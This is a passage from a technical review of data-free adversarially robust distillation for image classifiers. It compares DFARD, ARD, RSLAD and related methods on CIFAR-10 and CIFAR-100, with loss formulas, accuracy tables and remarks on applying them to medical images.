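Smoothing would make this failure partly visible. The guarantee is valid however bad the noise removal is. If the cleaned copies receive many different labels, *p* falls towards or below one half, and the guaranteed radius shrinks or disappears. But the guarantee covers only the answer's stability, not its correctness. If the generator turned every kidney cell into the same vague texture, the classifier might give them all the same answer with a high *p*. Detecting that requires some labelled images from the private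 domain.

In the closest medical evidence, DiffPure failed on colon tissue and partly succeeded on abdominal CT, using a generator trained for CIFAR-10 that is much smaller than a text-to-image model. A text-to-image model might do better because it was trained on far more kinds of image, probably including some medical ones. Its usefulness would probably still vary between medical domains. Anyone with even a few private images can quickly test it on their own domain by adding noise to the images, removing it with the generator and seeing whether the classifier still gives the right label.

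## Does a teacher that is already robust narrow the gap?

A robust teacher does narrow the gap, at least on small photographs. When the teacher is already robust and only its training images are missing, data-free training recovers 56% to 72% of the robust accuracy that the same small networks reach with real images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. DataFreeShield, which starts from an ordinary classifier, recovered 13% to 34% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Starting from a robust teacher is an easier problem, though, because someone has already adversarially trained the teacher on the real data, and the data-free step only has to pass its robustness on to another network.

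### Learning from a robust teacher

People usually train a second robust network because they need a smaller one. Small networks gain less from adversarial training than large ones, but large ones may be too big for a phone or a car. Distillation can get around this by training a small network, the student, to reproduce a large teacher's output probabilities. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) reports that a student gains some robustness from a robust teacher even through plain distillation. It gains more through the paper's own method, ARD, which also attacks the student's training images.

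Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, developed this into RSLAD, which provides the real-data reference here. It minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big)$$

The symbols have the same meanings as in DataFreeShield's loss, which has the same two terms but uses an ordinary classifier as *T*. The weight α sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. ARD differs from RSLAD mainly in using the true label for the clean image.

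On CIFAR-10, Zi and colleagues used a WRN-34-10 teacher with 53.08% robust accuracy at 8/255. Their ResNet-18 student, with less than a quarter of the teacher's parameters, reached 51.49%. Training on real images therefore gave the smaller network almost all of the teacher's robustness.

### How DFARD makes its images

Wang and colleagues kept these teachers but took away the real images. Their method, DFARD, trains an image generator alongside the student. The generator turns random noise and a chosen label *y* into an image *x̂*, and its loss is

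$$L_{\text{gen}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(T(\hat{x}),y\big) - (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\tau}\big(T(\hat{x}),S(\hat{x})\big)$$

The cross-entropy term CE is the same class loss that DataFreeShield uses, and it should keep the images similar to the lost training data. The other term rewards images on which the teacher and student disagree, because the student has the most to learn from them. After each generator update, the student trains on attacked versions of newly generated images.

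The weight λ depends on how sure the teacher is:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{C\,\overline{p_T}}$$

Here *C* is the number of classes and the bar denotes the average, over a batch, of the teacher's highest probability for each image. If the teacher gives ten classes equal probability, that average is 0.1 and λ is 1, so the generator is trained only to make its images recognisable. At an average of 0.5, λ drops to 0.2 and disagreement matters more. Wang and colleagues argue that images on which the teacher is nearly certain are poor training material, because its output then gives the student little more information than a class label would.

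The temperature τ controls how hard the student's task is. Both networks divide their raw scores by τ before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature gives flatter probabilities that are easier to match. With two classes whose scores differ by 4, the leading class gets 98% at τ = 1 but only 73% at τ = 4. DFARD sets the temperature from the student's progress:

$$\tau = \max\big(1,\; C\,\overline{|p_T - p_S|}\big)$$

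In this formula, *p*_S is the student's probability for the teacher's most likely class. On CIFAR-10, an average difference of 0.4 gives a temperature of 4, and once the difference falls to 0.1, the temperature stays at 1. The student's targets therefore start easy and get harder as the difference shrinks. In a short trial, Wang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature in steps worked better than keeping it constant or raising it.

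Adapting the balance helps more than adapting the temperature. With the best fixed values of both, a CIFAR-10 student had 23.95% robust accuracy. Adapting only the temperature raised this to 26.24%, adapting only the balance raised it to 29.92%, and adapting both raised it to 32.14%. The adaptive rules also remove the need to search for good settings.

### How much of the real-data result it recovers

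The table compares DFARD with both methods of distillation on real images. All figures are AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.

| Dataset and student | DFARD, no real images | ARD, real images | RSLAD, real images | Share of ARD | Share of RSLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 32.14 | 49.19 | 51.49 | 65 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 27.90 | 48.34 | 50.17 | 58 | 56 |
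| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 19.19 | 25.65 | 26.70 | 75 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 | 17.04 | 25.53 | 26.12 | 67 | 65 |

ARD is the closer comparison because Wang and colleagues say they trained their students with its loss. RSLAD better measures how much the real images can help, since it achieves better results with them. Choosing one over the other changes the share by only two or three points.

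If we count only accuracy above that of a constant predictor, RSLAD's CIFAR-10 shares fall to 53% and 45%. The same correction reduced DataFreeShield's best CIFAR-10 share from 34% to 14%, so the advantage of starting from a robust teacher looks larger with the correction.

DFARD can also be compared with adversarially training the same student on real images without a teacher. For that baseline, Zi and colleagues report 45.83% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 21.79% on CIFAR-100. DFARD reaches 70% of the CIFAR-10 figure and 88% of the CIFAR-100 figure. On CIFAR-100, learning from a robust teacher without real data therefore worked nearly as well for ResNet-18 as adversarial training on real images. For MobileNet-V2, the shares are lower, at 60% on CIFAR-10 and 69% on CIFAR-100.

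Part of the remaining gap comes from lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 student has 66.44% clean accuracy with DFARD and 83.38% with RSLAD. Under attack, the DFARD student keeps 48% of its correct answers and the RSLAD student keeps 62%. If the DFARD student had kept 62%, its robust accuracy would be about 41%, so roughly half of the 19-point gap in robust accuracy comes from lower clean accuracy and half from weaker resistance to attack. On CIFAR-100, the two ResNet-18 students keep similar fractions, 41% and 46%, so most of the gap comes from lower clean accuracy.

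The higher share on CIFAR-100 is surprising, since DataFreeShield seemed to fall further behind when there were more classes. A robust teacher's probabilities over 100 classes may give the student more information per image than probabilities over ten. But the CIFAR-100 teacher was also a different, larger network, WRN-70-16, which could also explain the higher share.

### Differences in training

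The two papers used the same teachers and students, and both generated training attacks with PGD-10 and a step size of 2/255. Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs in batches of 128, while Wang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs in batches of 256. The extra epochs can't account for much of the gap, because when Zi and colleagues extended ARD from 200 to 300 epochs, ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 49.19% to 49.70%.

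The number of images the students trained on is harder to compare. Wang and colleagues describe one generator update and five student updates per epoch, which would total only 200 generator updates and 1,000 student updates. But generating the CIFAR-10 images took 3.28 hours on an RTX 3090, far too long for 200 generator updates, so there were probably many more. If the students really received only 1,000 updates, longer training might close a good part of the gap.

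Both papers also report the version of the student from training that had the highest accuracy under a PGD attack. This makes little difference with real images, since RSLAD's final ResNet-18 had 51.32% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 0.17 points below the best version. DFARD's students may vary more, as they do in other methods whose images keep changing during training, so its published figures are probably a little optimistic for someone who has no real test images to select with.

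### Where the robustness comes from

Wang and colleagues' tests of other image generators suggest that most of the robustness comes from the robust teacher. They combined the ARD loss and the robust teachers with eight existing ways of making images without data. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the worst of these gave 20.38% robust accuracy, which is 40% of the RSLAD result, and the best, DeepInversion, gave 27.93%. DataFreeShield, with an ordinary teacher, reached only 14.79% at the same budget, even with the much larger WRN-28-10.

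Lee and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding DFARD with an ordinary teacher, and their results support the same conclusion. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.00% with ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, and 0.02% with WRN-28-10. The attack budget was only 4/255, so a stronger attack doesn't explain the low accuracy.

Those three zeros are less informative than they look, though, because the networks had failed to learn the task. Their clean accuracy was between 9.82% and 12.28%, about what guessing would give. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs are better evidence, because the rebuilt method produced networks with 66.59% to 82.03% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy. This is as expected if the method can pass on whatever a teacher has but can't create robustness that the teacher lacks.

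A student with an ordinary teacher can still gain some robustness. Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD on real CIFAR-10 images with three kinds of label and got the following results for ResNet-18.

| Labels for the real images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from a robust teacher | 83.38 | 51.49 |
| True labels, slightly softened | 85.67 | 47.88 |
| Probabilities from an ordinary teacher | 85.02 | 42.87 |

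Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered the student's robustness by less than nine points. The student still learned most of its robustness because it trained on attacked versions of in-domain images. It did worse with an ordinary teacher than with no teacher, which Zi and colleagues attribute to the ordinary teacher's labels not being robust.

Something similar holds for good synthetic images. Lee and colleagues tried the ARD and RSLAD losses on DataFreeShield's CIFAR-10 images, with an ordinary WRN-28-10 as the teacher. Both losses gave 31.16% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 41.40% for DataFreeShield's own loss on the same images. The ordinary teacher alone therefore can't explain why the rebuilt DFARD collapsed. Its images, or the way its generator and student train together, must also have contributed, and the substitute generator may have made the collapse worse.

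A robust teacher seems to matter more as the images get worse. With real photographs it adds a useful few points, with DataFreeShield's images it would probably add more, and DFARD appears to depend on it almost completely. It could help both through its labels and by guiding the generator to make images with fewer features that an attacker can easily change. Generating images with a robust teacher and labelling them with a non-robust one, and then the reverse, would show which effect is larger.

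This limits what DFARD offers the owner of private data. A hospital that can adversarially train its blood-cell classifier before publishing it already has a robust model, which outsiders can use as it is. DFARD lets them make a smaller version, but one that is considerably less accurate. If the hospital published only an ordinary classifier, DFARD wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it is unknown how well robustness transfers between medical classifiers without data.

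### An early result: Data Impressions

The idea that synthetic images can carry a teacher's robustness is older than DFARD. In *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*, Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021) say they were the first to study the robustness of students trained without data. They adjusted noise until the teacher gave it a chosen set of class probabilities, such as mostly cat with some dog. To make these targets realistic, they estimated how similar two classes are from the angle between their weights in the teacher's last layer. The method uses no batch-normalisation statistics, so it also works on networks that don't store them.

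Their students then learned by plain distillation, with no attacks during training. On CIFAR-10, a robust teacher had 46.53% accuracy under PGD and its student had 24.92%, or 54% of the teacher's figure. The student of an ordinary teacher had 15.24%. These results come from small networks that weren't tested with AutoAttack, so they can't be compared with DFARD's.

The headline accuracies also overstate robustness as this comparison defines it. The attack changed the predicted class of 99.86% of test images for the ordinary teacher's student, so at most 0.14% can have stayed correct. Nearly all of that student's 15.24% accuracy under attack must come from images that it first got wrong and that the attack happened to push into the right class. For the robust teacher's student, the attack changed 86.62% of predictions, so at most 13.38% of images can have stayed correct. Robustness did pass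 from teacher to student, but much less than the headline accuracy suggests.

### Copying a robust model, and later work

A student can get closer to its teacher than DFARD's student did. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, trained a copy of a robust CIFAR-10 model using only synthetic queries. The copy had 39.51% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 47.91% for the original model. A rival method that used real images from outside the original model's training set reached 28.33%. In this comparison, carefully made synthetic images worked better than real but mismatched ones. DataFreeShield's synthetic images also mostly beat CIFAR-10 photographs on the medical datasets.

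The copy recovered 82% of its target's robust accuracy, but this isn't comparable with the shares in the DFARD table, which are measured against students trained on real images. The copy and its target were both ResNet-18 networks, and Zi and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 student trained on real images can surpass a ResNet-18 teacher. Measured against the 51.49% robust accuracy of their student, the copy's share is 77%. This is well above DFARD's 62% for the same student, even though DFARD's teacher was more robust than the copied model. A robust teacher can therefore pass on more robustness without data than DFARD achieved.

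*ProARD* (2025), a paper on distilling robust students of many sizes, cites another data-free method, DERD, which Zhou and colleagues presented in 2024. *FERD* reports that students trained on equal numbers of synthetic images per class are still much less robust on some classes than on others, and that their robustness also varies with the class an attacker aims for.

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. A student that averages 28% over ten classes might reach 40% on trucks and 5% on cats. *FERD* generates more images for the weakest classes to reduce this gap. It reports a gain on the worst class of 15.1% under a single-step attack, but the gain under AutoAttack is the 6.4% mentioned earlier, which is a reason for caution about the larger figure.
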